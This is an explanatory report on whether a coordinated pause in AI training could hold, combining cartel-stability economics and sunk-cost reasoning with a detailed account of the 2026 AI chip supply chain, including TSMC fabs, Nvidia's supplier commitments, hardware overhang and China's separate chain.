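# Chip factories already built and the feasibility of a coordinated pause in AI training

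## What a pause would restrict, and why plants already built keep running

A coordinated pause in AI training is an agreement among developers or governments to halt or cap the training of AI models beyond a stated level for a stated time. During training, thousands of specialised chips work together for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Inference is running the finished model for users. A pause need not restrict inference, so people could keep using existing AI services while work on stronger models was on hold.

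A company can stop training on its own, but its competitors can carry on. A coordinated pause has to bind several parties who distrust one another and who own or have contracted for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of chips, data centres and chip factories. Whether it could last depends partly on what owners do with expensive equipment when they may no longer put it to its best use, and partly on what stops parties from cheating when they already own the equipment to do so. Economists studied both problems long before large AI models existed.

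### Four things a pause could limit

The narrowest agreement would cap the compute (computing power, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations) that a developer may spend training any one model. The developer would give up its largest training runs but keep its chips, which it could mostly switch to inference or smaller experiments. This makes the cap fairly easy to accept, but also easy to break, since the developer can switch the same chips back. The other parties would therefore need a way to check how the developer is using its chips.

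An agreement could go further and limit the use of existing chips, such as by sealing some of them or allowing only inference. The chips' owners would then bear the cost, because an idle chip earns nothing and continues to age.

A limit on the production of new chips would mostly restrict different companies than a pause in AI training would, because few of the firms that run fabs, the factories that make chips on silicon wafers, also train AI models. If a pause covers training but not chip production, the installed stock of chips keeps growing while the pause lasts. This creates a hardware overhang, a buildup of compute that allows a sudden jump in training when the pause ends.

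Governments could also ban the construction of new fabs. A fab produces its first useful output years after the decision to build it, so a ban would take nothing away from AI developers this year or next. It would limit how fast anyone could expand supply after a pause broke down or expired. In general, the closer a limit is to the training run, the sooner it takes effect and the sooner a party can undo it.

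### Sunk and avoidable cost

Factories that are already built usually won't wind down by themselves if an agreement removes part of the demand for chips.

If a plant cost $20 billion to build and its owner writes that off over five years, the accounts show $4 billion a year in depreciation. Running the plant takes another $3 billion a year for power, materials and some of the wages, which is an avoidable cost because it ends if the plant stops. The $20 billion is a sunk cost because no later decision can recover it, and depreciation only spreads it over several years of accounts.

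With revenue of $8 billion a year, the plant reports a profit of $1 billion. If revenue falls to $4 billion, it reports a loss of $3 billion, but the owner still does better by keeping it open. Closing would save $3 billion a year in operating costs but give up $4 billion in revenue, leaving the owner $1 billion a year worse off. The reported loss would grow to $4 billion, because depreciation continues either way. The plant therefore keeps running until revenue drops below $3 billion.

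The same owner would not build a second plant, because every cost is still avoidable before construction starts. A new plant needs at least $7 billion a year in revenue just to recover its cost, with no return for investors. If annual revenue per plant is between $3 billion and $7 billion, existing plants keep running and nobody builds new ones.

The owner of a half-finished plant will complete it if the finished plant would earn more than the remaining construction cost. Suppose the owner has spent $12 billion of a planned $20 billion when the market weakens, and the finished plant would now bring in $6 billion a year for five years. After running costs of $3 billion a year, and ignoring interest, it would earn $15 billion in total. The owner will spend the remaining $8 billion, even though the whole project will lose $5 billion. If the plant would bring in only $4 billion a year, it would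 earn $5 billion in total, and the owner would abandon it. So if a pause begins late in a building boom, owners will still finish many plants that no one would start at that point.

A stranded asset is one that loses much of its value early because rules or demand change. The plant in the example has a book value of $12 billion after two years. If revenue then settles at $4 billion a year, the plant will earn $3 billion after running costs over its three remaining years, and the owner must write off about $9 billion. Somebody will lobby hard against that loss. But the plant will keep running, because it still earns $1 billion a year more than it costs to run. If the owner goes bankrupt, creditors who seize the plant will run it for the same reason, or sell it cheaply to someone who will.

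Contracts change who bears the loss but have little effect on output. Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays even if it does not take the goods. Refusing delivery saves it nothing, so it will normally take the chips and find some use for them.

In a pause, a fall in demand would therefore stop new construction well before it stopped production, and getting owners to idle finished plants would take an order or a payment. In the example, an owner with revenue of $4 billion would want at least a little over $1 billion a year to close voluntarily, and with revenue of $8 billion, at least a little over $5 billion. The payments would have to be larger if the pause began when business was good.

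### Why members break agreements to hold back

Producers with too much capacity have often tried to limit output together, as a cartel. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, runs the best-known quota system, in which each member's permitted output, or quota, is calculated from a figure called the baseline. Limiting supply raises the price, which benefits the members but also gives them a reason to break the agreement. Each extra unit earns more, and a member with idle capacity can produce it at avoidable cost alone.

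The prospect of a price war deters such a member from cheating. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) derive the standard condition for this deterrent to work among firms that compete repeatedly. C is a member's profit per period while everyone complies, D is its profit in the single period when it cheats, and P is its profit per period in the price war that follows, with D > C > P. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one dollar due a period from now, which is 1/(1 + R) at an interest rate of R per period. A patient member has a δ near 1.

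Complying for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Cheating brings D at once and P in every later period, which is worth D + δP/(1 − δ). Multiply both by 1 − δ and rearrange, and compliance is worth at least as much as cheating when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − P).

The numerator is the gain from cheating once, and the denominator is that gain plus C − P, the loss in each period of the price war.

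Suppose a member earns C = 10 by complying and P = 4 once the others punish it for cheating. If its plant is nearly full, it can produce only a little extra, so its payoff from cheating, D, might be 12. The threshold is then 2/8, or 0.25, and almost any member that cares about the future will comply. If the same member has a lot of spare capacity, meaning output it could add quickly with its existing plant, D might be 18, and the threshold rises to 8/14, or 0.57. But if the other members also have spare capacity, they can flood the market in reply. If that drives P down to 0, the threshold falls to 8/18, or 0.44. Spare capacity therefore makes cheating more profitable but also makes the punishment worse, and either effect can be the larger one.

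Whether the discount factor meets these thresholds depends on the length of a "period" in the formula, which is the time for which a cheat profits before the others find out and respond. At an interest rate of 10 per cent a year, the discount factor is 0.91 over one year, well above the 0.57 needed when D is 18 and P is 4. Over six years it is 0.56, just too low. An agreement that would survive with yearly inspection could therefore fail if cheating stayed hidden for six years.

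Multiplying C, D and P in the formula by a thousand leaves the threshold unchanged, and Ivaldi and colleagues note that market size drops out of their condition. In this model, the difficulty of keeping a pause therefore depends on how large the gain from cheating is relative to the loss that follows, not on how much money is committed to AI chips.

The threshold also rises with the number of firms, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to steal. In the simplest case, where a cheating firm captures the whole market and a price war wipes out all profit, the threshold for n firms is 1 − 1/n, which gives 0.50 for two firms, 0.67 for three and 0.80 for five. Innovation raises it as well, because a firm that may soon lose its market anyway has little to fear from a price war. If in each period there is a probability ρ that one firm makes a breakthrough that drives the others out,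 two firms need a discount factor of 1/(2(1 − ρ)). A 10 per cent chance per period raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.56, a 25 per cent chance raises it to 0.67, and at 50 per cent no degree of patience is enough.

A known end date also weakens a pause. The calculations above assume that the pause has no end. If everyone knows the last period in advance, nobody can punish cheating in that period, so each member expects the others to cheat then. Good behaviour in the period before it then earns no reward, and the same argument applies to each earlier period, back to the start. Real parties do not reason so mechanically, but a pause "for a stated time" still has this weakness, and a pause that lasts until some condition is met has less of it.

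### Spare capacity, in theory and in the laboratory

*Price Setting Supergames with Capacity Constraints* (Brock and Scheinkman, 1985) models how production capacity affects a cartel. Adding one more firm of a given size shrinks every other member's share at the cartel price, which weakens the agreement, but it also increases what everyone loses if the cartel collapses, which strengthens it. The best price the cartel can enforce therefore does not move steadily in one direction as capacity grows, and a cartel is not necessarily safest when its members have almost no plant to cheat with.

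The algebra is in an earlier working version, where Brock and Scheinkman (1981) assume identical firms, a constant unit cost up to capacity, straight-line demand and a threat to compete for ever once anyone undercuts. Their formulas give these thresholds for five firms, if the output that a monopolist would choose is 100:

| Joint capacity of the five firms | Discount factor needed to hold the monopoly price |
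|---|---|
| 100 or less | None, since there is no output to hold back |
| Just above 100 | Close to 1 |
| 143 | 0.70 |
| 167 | 0.60 |
| 200 | 0.56 |
| 250 | 0.60 |
| 500 or more | 0.80 |

When capacity is just above 100, the cartel is very weak because even all-out production would barely lower the price, so a member who cheats gains a little and risks almost nothing. As capacity grows, a price war would do more damage, and the cartel is strongest when the five plants could together supply everything customers would buy at a price equal to cost. From 250 upwards, a price war already eliminates all profit, so more capacity only increases the gain from cheating. That gain stops growing at 500, when each firm could serve the whole cartel market alone.

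Brock and Scheinkman took the plants as given. In *Dynamic Duopoly*, Benoit and Krishna (1987) let two firms choose their capacity as well as their prices. When capacity is hard to change, the firms generally end up with some of it idle. Benoit and Krishna treat the expense of this idle capacity as the cost of enforcing the firms' agreement, and it keeps their profits below a monopolist's. *Excess Capacity and Collusion* (Davidson and Deneckere, 1990) studies only the outcomes of the same model in which firms collude over price and compete over investment. The working paper of the same name (Davidson and Deneckere, 1986) found idle capacity in every outcome except those in which the firms behave as ordinary competitors in output, and always found less of it when the firms colluded less.

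The papers agree that spare capacity can support restraint but differ over how far. Davidson and Deneckere find that idle plant and collusion rise and fall together, while Brock and Scheinkman find that more capacity helps collusion up to a point and then hurts it. Nocke (1999), in *Cartel stability under capacity constraints*, rejects this approach because it checks only whether a member would rather comply than cheat, not whether a firm would rather join than stay outside. An outsider sells as much as it can at a price that the members' restraint keeps high. Nocke finds that once firms can choose to stay out, large cartels cannot last when excess capacity is high, which is what most economists believed before the repeated-game models.

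His objection seems the more serious one for a pause. A treaty among the largest developers would leave some countries and companies outside, and they would benefit from the lower risk without giving anything up. But how much an outsider matters depends on its size. In *Collusion Sustainability with a Capacity Constrained Firm* (2022), a firm with limited capacity among larger ones has little incentive to break a cartel, and under some conditions the large firms do better to leave it out.

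Unequal size among the members themselves is more harmful. Compte, Jenny and Rey (2003), in *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion*, attribute the ambiguous results of earlier work to the assumption that every firm has the same capacity. The ambiguity shrinks when firms are unequal. The largest firm gains most from cheating and has least to fear, because its rivals cannot produce much in response. In the two-firm version that Ivaldi and colleagues present, where the firms sell in proportion to their capacity and neither could supply the whole market alone, the threshold equals the larger firm's share of total capacity. It is 0.50 when the firms are equal and 0.75 when one is three times the size of the other.

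Sharing out the market by capacity is the most stable division in that model, but it rewards whoever builds most before the talks. *Cartels, Profits and Excess Capacity* (Osborne and Pitchik, 1987) models two firms that first build and then bargain over quotas. Each firm's share depends on the damage it could do if the talks failed. If each unit of capacity costs less than half the monopoly profit on that unit, the firms build more than their quotas will ever let them use, purely to bargain with. Announcing that an AI pause will start in two years, with each party's allowance set by the compute it then owns, would probably lead to the same overbuilding.

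Osborne and Pitchik think firms are much less likely to agree on cutting capacity than on raising prices. A price change is easy to reverse, but a firm that has scrapped capacity while its rival cheated is left in a weak position. The four limits on AI divide in the same way. A cap on training runs resembles the price agreement, since each party keeps its chips and can answer a violation by training again. An agreement to destroy chips or close fabs removes the means of replying along with the means of cheating, so a party that doubts the others will prefer to keep both.

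These are theoretical results, and tests of them are sobering. In *Excess Capacity and Pricing in Bertrand-Edgeworth Markets* (Fonseca and Normann, 2013), 126 students played competing firms in groups of two or three. Each group faced 300 simulated customers who would pay up to 100 for one unit. Play lasted at least 30 rounds, after which each round had a five-in-six chance of leading to another, so nobody knew which would be last. In the two-firm markets, the average price fell from 85 when joint capacity was 350 to 40 when it was 600. Both players charged the full 100 in 16 per cent of rounds at the lowest capacity and in no more than 2 per cent at any higher one, while groups of three never all charged 100 in the same round.

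By the formula, the students could have sustained restraint. The required discount factor in these markets was 0.50 for pairs and 0.33 for trios, and the actual figure, based on the chance of another round, was about 0.83. A discount factor above the threshold makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the players must also reach the same agreement and trust it. The students could do so only by typing prices into a terminal. Negotiators can talk, which should help, but this experiment doesn't show how much.

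Field evidence on excess capacity suggests the opposite, at least about how cartels begin. Paha's *Cartel Formation with Endogenous Capacity and Demand Uncertainty* reviews 41 European Commission cartel decisions from 2001 to 2010, and in 13 of them excess capacity was named as a suspected cause. The sample includes only cartels that the Commission caught, so it can't show how often excess capacity leads to no cartel. Firms with idle plants evidently do look for ways to agree, but whether the agreement holds may depend on the business cycle. According to *Collusion with Capacity Constraints*, tight capacity makes collusion harder in a boom, because firms already selling everything they can make have little to lose from a price war. With more capacity, collusion is easier in a boom.

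### What restraint pays the members of a pause

A cartel's restraint raises its members' profits, so C exceeds P in money, which every member can measure. A pause in AI training does not inherently raise profits. A developer that gives up its next model loses sales or competitive position, and in return it gets lower risk, its rivals' restraint, or both.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer earns 10 a year in an open race and 7 under a pause. Counting money alone, C is 7 and P is 10, so the developer does better if the pause breaks down, and no degree of patience makes compliance worthwhile. Now suppose the developer believes that the race carries dangers it would pay 5 a year to avoid, and that the pause removes them. P falls to 5. If cheating would bring 12 for a year, the threshold is 5/7, or 0.71. A developer that would pay 8 to avoid the danger has a threshold of 0.50,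 while one that would pay 3 or less does no better under the pause than in the race. The parties to a pause must therefore first share some estimate of the danger, whereas oil producers can agree that a higher price is good for them even if they disagree about almost everything else.

Rivals' restraint also saves a developer the money it spends on training only to match them. If the pause saves it 2 a year, C rises from 7 to 9, and with the danger at 5 the threshold drops to 3/7, or 0.43. A developer that believes there is no danger still prefers the race, 10 against 9, so these savings make a pause easier for parties who already want one but do not persuade the rest. Savings of more than 3 would make even that developer prefer a pause, and a developer losing heavily on each new model might save that much.

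The repeated game also assumes that there is always a next round in which to punish. Unlike a price cut, which ends when the price goes back up, a trained model stays trained. Breakout, a secret or open return to the restricted activity, could therefore leave the other parties facing an accomplished fact. The response window, the time they have to act before the cheat gains a decisive lead, may be short. Ivaldi and colleagues describe the same problem with factories. When capacity never wears out, a firm that deviates by building more imposes a "fait accompli" on its competitors. They cite the economist Kai-Uwe Kühn's analysis of a paper-industry merger, in which collusion over capacity was impossible when demand was constant and plant did not wear out. The problem is less severe when demand grows fast or plant wears out fast, because rivals soon get another chance to build and so to retaliate.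 Chips age quickly and demand for them has been growing, which leaves room for retaliation in hardware, but this does not help much against a lead in models if having the lead makes it easier to extend.

Ivaldi and colleagues also call collusion over research and development "very unlikely", because outsiders cannot easily observe research and its results are uncertain and arrive late. This ought to worry advocates of a pause, since training a frontier model is closer to research than to selling a commodity. But the judgment concerns firms that coordinate without a contract, since competition law usually forbids them to make one. Governments can sign a pause openly, send inspectors and fine violators. A fine reduces D, so when C is 10 and D is 18, an expected penalty of 8 removes any gain from cheating, however impatient the member is. If inspectors would catch only half of all violations,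 the fine must be 16 to produce that expected penalty, and a government that is itself the violator may decline to pay.

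## The AI chip supply chain at the end of 2026: what is built, contracted and still avoidable

Companies in several countries share the work of making an AI chip. Nvidia, the American company that sells most AI chips, designs them but owns no chip factories. It pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make the processors and buys memory from other firms, among them SK hynix of South Korea. Packaging companies join the parts, contract manufacturers such as Foxconn build them into servers, and cloud firms and AI developers install the servers in data centres. If one stage stops, the chips and parts that have already passed it keep moving towards the data centres.

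### From an empty site to a working fab

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. During the ramp-up, engineers raise both the number of wafers the plant can process and the share of chips on each wafer that work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimates four to five years in total, including permits and other preparations before construction. US environmental reviews alone averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although Epoch AI expects them to cause less delay now. A new manufacturing process takes even longer, and TSMC allows five to seven years for its next generation, A14, from the start of development to high-volume output.

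Once the building is up, the owner still has to fill it with tools. The most important are the lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto the wafer with light. They come mostly from the Dutch company ASML, and Epoch AI puts the delivery time at 12 to 18 months. In January 2026, TSMC (2026) described the building for its second Arizona fab as complete and planned to install the tools during the year. The tools were still going in that October, and volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027, at least eighteen months after the building was ready. Tools usually cost far more than the building, so a company with a finished but empty building can still avoid most of the expense.

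TSMC's 2026 spending will therefore produce few chips this year. In January the company budgeted $52–56 billion for 2026, and Wei said the money would add "almost none" to that year's output and "a little bit" to 2027's. He expected the real supply in 2028 and 2029. TSMC raised the budget to $60–64 billion in July and left it there in October, while lifting its forecast of 2026 sales growth to 44 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The extra $8 billion is unlikely to produce chips any sooner than the rest.

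Companies can increase chip output more quickly by upgrading or expanding existing sites. Epoch AI estimates that a major upgrade of an existing fab takes about two years. TSMC is converting tools from its 5-nanometre lines to the newer 3-nanometre process. (These figures name successive generations of manufacturing, with smaller numbers for newer ones.) It also plans to close two old fabs that handle small wafers and use the space to support leading-edge production. In October it decided to add another 3-nanometre fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028. That is at most 21 months after the announcement, less than Wei's two to three years. TSMC already runs a cluster of fabs in Tainan, which probably helps, and some of the preparation may have begun before the announcement. A company that kept its sites, staff and suppliers through a pause on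 construction could likewise avoid starting from scratch afterwards.

TSMC appears to have nearly 20 fabs under construction. *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the October call, mentions nearly 25 projects in its summary, but in its transcript Wei says nearly 20, which fits his breakdown of 13 fabs in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. A new Tainan fab should start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the first half of 2027, followed by the Arizona fab in the third quarter and fabs in Tainan and Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects to more than double its annual capacity for 2-nanometre chips in 2027. Even if nobody broke ground on another fab, the plants now under construction would keep adding supply until about 2029.

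### From a wafer to a running data centre

A wafer of leading-edge chips typically spends three to four months in the fab and goes through many hundreds of steps. TSMC's accounts are consistent with that. At the end of September 2026 its inventory equalled 82 days of its cost of sales, a figure that can be shorter than the time in the fab because unfinished wafers are valued only at the cost incurred so far.

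High-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes longer to make, roughly half a year. It is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and feeds it data, and the manufacturer has to thin, stack and test the chips after making them. Some HBM stacks also rest on a base chip that TSMC makes on its 3-nanometre lines, so HBM and processors both need that scarce capacity.

Advanced packaging, which then mounts the processor and its memory close together as one unit, is a separate bottleneck. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. The finished unit sits on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the server, and expanding substrate output takes almost as long as upgrading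 a fab. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that Kinsus, a Taiwanese manufacturer, had agreed to expand its substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the present level. Although Kinsus is building on an existing campus, production should begin in the second half of 2027 and reach the planned capacity in the third quarter of 2028.

Epoch AI estimates that tens of thousands of chips take about half a year to arrive if the buyer already has somewhere to put them. A data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips takes one to two years, and a very large one with its own power plant takes two to three. Individual projects vary widely. The AI company xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 gigawatts, has a lead time of four to five years.

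Companies can put up buildings and power plants while the chips are still in production, so a data centre's opening date depends on whichever takes longest. In January, Wei said that cloud firms had planned their power supplies five or six years earlier and that the supply of TSMC's wafers was holding them back. He now seems less willing to take this on trust. TSMC has begun sending its own teams to check building progress and power supplies at American data centres, so that its chips do not end up in storage. If buildings or power fell behind, chips would accumulate in storage, and an agreement that counted only the chips in operation would miss them.

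### Money spent and money promised

TSMC's capital spending was $11.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $15.7 billion in the second and $13.8 billion in the third. To meet its budget it would have to spend another $19–23 billion in the fourth, so by December most of the year's budget has been spent. 张 reports forecasts for 2027 ranging from $75 billion, the average in a Bloomberg survey, to $90 billion from the bank UBS. Much of that spending is already committed too. If lithography machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive, TSMC must already have ordered nearly all those it expects to receive in 2027.

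Nvidia's commitments to suppliers are larger, and rose from $119 billion to $279 billion to $390 billion in three successive quarters of 2026. The last figure comes from Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Memory made up more than half of the $279 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* put the company's memory purchases at up to $160 billion, including a supply agreement with SK hynix.

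Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter to 25 October, so the goods it sold cost it about $29 billion. At that rate, $390 billion would cover more than thirteen quarters of costs. If Nvidia's sales and costs keep doubling every year, as they have lately, the same sum would cover between six and seven quarters. Nvidia is betting that demand for AI chips will at least hold up until 2028.

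Shilov puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion. The other $150 billion or so is presumably mostly promises to customers, such as guarantees that help them finance data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reported that supply commitments rose by nearly $250 billion in a single quarter, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis. The three quarterly totals don't show a rise that large, so SemiAnalysis may be counting other kinds of promise. The same article reported that even Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had apparently begun to doubt that the strategy could last.

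### What a buyer could cancel

The published totals do not separate take-or-pay purchases from orders that Nvidia could postpone or drop. The words "up to" in the memory figure suggest that Nvidia could choose to buy less. The firmest terms probably cover capacity that a supplier builds for one customer. Kinsus, for example, would take a large risk by expanding capacity dedicated to Nvidia without some guarantee of payment.

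Wafer orders for future quarters look easier to cancel, at least while chips are scarce, because TSMC can sell the capacity to the next customer in line and lose nothing. But in a pause, many customers might want to cancel in the same month. TSMC would have nobody to replace them, so it would have good reason to hold each of them to its contract. Buyers who judged their exposure to a pause by how easily they could cancel in 2026 would therefore underestimate it.

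TSMC could still change or drop its latest expansion plans. In July it announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which would pay for probably four or more additional fabs and brought its planned investment there to $265 billion. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei gave no firm schedule because it depended on the market and customer demand. In October he said that TSMC had sent a team to assess sites in Texas and was discussing whether it could use capacity at Terafab, a fab project led by Elon Musk.

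Fabs under construction fall in between, depending on how many tools the owner has paid for. TSMC would almost certainly finish the second Arizona fab. It could more easily delay the Tainan fab it announced in October, and might then move the tools on order to another plant. The table sorts the main items this way.

| Item at the end of 2026 | Status | Who would lose first if it stopped |
|---|---|---|
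| AI chips running in data centres | Built | Cloud firms, AI developers and their lenders |
| TSMC fabs in production | Built | TSMC |
| Wafers and memory already in process | Partly made, and normally finished | Nvidia and other chip designers |
| Second Arizona fab (due third quarter of 2027) | Mostly built | TSMC and the governments that supported it |
| Lithography machines for delivery in 2027 | Contracted | TSMC or ASML, depending on the terms |
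| Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments | Contracted, partly with room to withdraw | Nvidia, then memory and packaging firms |
| Substrate expansion at Kinsus | Contracted, mostly unbuilt | Kinsus or Nvidia, depending on the terms |
| Further Tainan fab (due first half of 2028) | Largely avoidable | TSMC |
| Extra $100 billion in Arizona | Avoidable | Arizona, which would miss out on the jobs |
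| Texas sites and use of Terafab | Avoidable | Nobody yet |

### Who would bear the loss

A pause limited to training might not reduce chip sales at first. TSMC cannot make as many leading-edge chips as its customers want, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, attributes much of the growth in demand to AI agents, which use compute when they run as well as when developers train them. If buyers wanted 130 chips for every 100 the fabs could make, a pause that cut demand by 20 would still leave every fab full. Actual demand may be lower than customers' forecasts suggest, though. Wei said of those forecasts, "You put all the truth together, it's not a truth." Each customer may be sincere about its own plans, but they cannot all win the market share those plans assume.

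If the pause cut demand below supply, cloud firms would drop the orders they had not yet signed, but Nvidia would still owe its suppliers. If its sales halved, Nvidia would need only about $58 billion of parts a year, and its existing commitments would cover more than six years of purchases. Most of those parts would be out of date long before then. Nvidia has already written off chips it could not sell after the US government restricted sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025.

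Nvidia would do better to halve its prices and sell all its chips than to keep its prices and sell half as many. On the October quarter's figures, halving prices would bring in about $58 billion. The goods would cost $29 billion and operating expenses would be $9 billion, leaving a profit of about $20 billion. Lower prices would also attract buyers who want to run AI services but cannot afford the chips now. A fall in demand would therefore reduce Nvidia's profits well before it reduced the number of chips entering data centres.

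TSMC could also absorb a large fall in revenue. Its operating margin was 58.7 per cent in the third quarter, so with costs unchanged, revenue could fall by more than half before the company reported an operating loss. Those costs include depreciation on fabs it has already paid for, so revenue would have to fall further still before closing a plant saved cash. TSMC also held about $126 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of September. Memory makers have been through several gluts, and their margins can disappear quickly, but they too would start from a high level. In July, Wei mentioned a memory company with a gross margin of 86 per cent.

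Parties further along the chain are more vulnerable. Cloud firms own the chips and data centres, and if a pause pushed training chips into inference, the price of renting compute would fall for all of them at once. Chips or rental income that lenders had accepted as security would lose value just as borrowers struggled to pay. Any guarantees Nvidia has given on its customers' behalf would come due at the same time, so it would have to pay customers' debts while losing their business. TSMC has no such exposure because, as Wei told analysts in July, it does not finance its customers or their customers.

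US federal, state and city authorities have supported TSMC's Arizona fabs, and Japan and Germany have supported plants in their own countries. Governments that signed a pause would therefore also lose, because it would reduce the value of factories they had helped pay for. Companies with plants in politically important constituencies would point this out to them.

### If new orders stopped tomorrow

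The growth in AI chip sales can be used to estimate roughly how much computing power would still arrive after buyers stopped ordering. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Growth of 2.5-fold a year means that each quarter's sales are about 1.257 times the previous quarter's, since 1.257 multiplied by itself four times is 2.5. Call the latest quarter's sales 1. The quarter before was 1/1.257, or 0.80, the one before that 0.63, and so on back. Adding up the whole series gives

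1 + 0.80 + 0.63 + 0.50 + … = 1/(1 − 1/1.257) ≈ 4.9.

The installed stock of AI compute is therefore about 4.9 times the latest quarter's sales, and 60 per cent of it was added in the last year.

The next table compares four delivery scenarios based on this result. "Now" is the stock installed when orders stop.

| Deliveries after the stop | Stock after one year | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
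| None at all | 1.0 times now | 1.0 times now |
| Two quarters at the present rate, then none | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Present rate throughout | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Growth continues at 2.5-fold a year | 2.5 | 6.3 |

The top row would require governments to intercept finished chips. The row with two quarters of deliveries roughly matches what would happen if manufacturers finished the wafers and memory already in process and then started no more. Flat deliveries for a year, which raise the stock by about 80 per cent, are closer to what existing contracts imply, because Nvidia's commitments would cover more than three years at the present rate. Even so, flat deliveries would add 45 per cent less to the stock over the next year than if recent growth continued.

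These figures assume constant past growth, but growth was faster in 2023, at roughly sixfold according to Epoch AI. The older part of the stock is therefore smaller than the formula implies, though that part is small anyway. Using sixfold growth for all sales before 2024 lowers the ratio from 4.9 to about 4.7, and a year of flat deliveries then adds 86 per cent rather than 82.

The calculation also leaves out retirements. At this rate of growth, chips more than four years old make up under 3 per cent of the stock, so scrapping all of them would hardly change the starting point. Retirements would matter more in a long pause, because the large batches from 2025 and 2026 would wear out at about the same time and there would be fewer new chips to replace them.

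Raw computing power may understate how fast capacity is growing for some uses. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents, counting all chips sold to date, had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips suit that work better. It expects this growth to slow. Even so, if deliveries of the latest chips continued during a pause, they would add more agent capacity than the table suggests, and the overhang when the pause ended would depend on which chips had arrived as well as how many.

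### Whether growth would slow without a pause

Epoch AI also argues that lead times will slow the growth of compute even without any agreement. Its first premise is that investors will not commit trillions of dollars at once, because the returns are too uncertain, so they expand in steps and look at the results of each before paying for the next. Its second is that each step takes longer than the last. A company that needs a little compute can rent it within days. One that needs a billion dollars' worth has to buy chips, then build data centres and power plants, and at around $300 billion it needs new fabs. Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time.

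Epoch AI applied its estimate of lengthening delays to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In 2025 OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but the lengthening delays would push that to about 2035. Epoch AI acknowledges that the delay might grow by only four months for each tenfold increase, and that enough political will could shorten it.

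Since then, growth in chip sales has indeed slowed from its 2023 pace, but the largest data centres have kept growing quickly. Epoch AI put the first Colossus at about 300 megawatts in 2025 and called it the largest AI supercomputer it knew of. By September 2026 its successor, Colossus 2, had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia's data-centre revenue rose 110 per cent in the year to October, and TSMC raised its forecast for 2026 growth from a little over 30 per cent in April to 44 per cent in October.

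Nvidia's contracts also weaken the premise that investors wait for results before investing. The company has promised to buy parts years ahead, so its suppliers don't have to judge the returns themselves. TSMC has acted more as Epoch AI predicted, since it has set no dates for its additional Arizona fabs. A slowdown still seems likely at some point, but probably later than Epoch AI expected in 2025.

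A slowdown of this kind would help an agreement by leaving the parties less supply growth to restrain. But longer lead times also mean more half-finished plants at any given moment. A company that spends $60 billion a year on three-year projects has about $180 billion worth under way. If they take five years, it has $300 billion worth, roughly half of it already spent, which gives its owners more reason to argue for finishing the projects.

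Epoch AI adds that lead times limit a developer's total compute more than they limit its largest training run. A developer could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two just by moving chips from other work.

### China's separate chain

Almost none of this applies directly to China. US export rules keep Nvidia's best chips and the most advanced lithography machines out of the country, so Chinese companies have built their own supply chain. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, and its Ascend chips are made in Chinese fabs that use older equipment.

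In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* estimated that Huawei's centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI attributes the gap to chips rather than electricity, which China has in abundance. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. China's total compute also includes imported chips and many smaller centres, so this comparison of two sites does not give its share of the world's compute.

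Horinger would have to double almost four times to match the current size of Colossus 2. If it doubled every nine months, as world chip sales do, that would take about three years. Huawei can keep up that pace only if its suppliers can process enough wafers, and they cannot simply buy the machines that TSMC buys.

Chinese chips are already good enough for commercial use. In December 2026 the news site TechNode reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, had said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Handling live traffic is inference, so this does not prove that the chips would do as well in a large training run. But every Huawei chip that serves users can free an imported chip for training.

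If orders at TSMC stopped, Huawei's suppliers could still carry on making chips. Suppose, as an invented example, that China's yearly output of AI chips equals 5 per cent of the rest of the world's, measured in computing power, and doubles every year. If output elsewhere also doubles, China stays at 5 per cent. If an agreement freezes output everywhere except China, China would match the rest of the world in a little over four years. American and Taiwanese negotiators would therefore want any limit on chip production to cover Chinese fabs from the start, however little those fabs make today.

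## AI hardware already idled by rules or by choice: H20 chips, Microsoft's freeze and OpenAI's pauses

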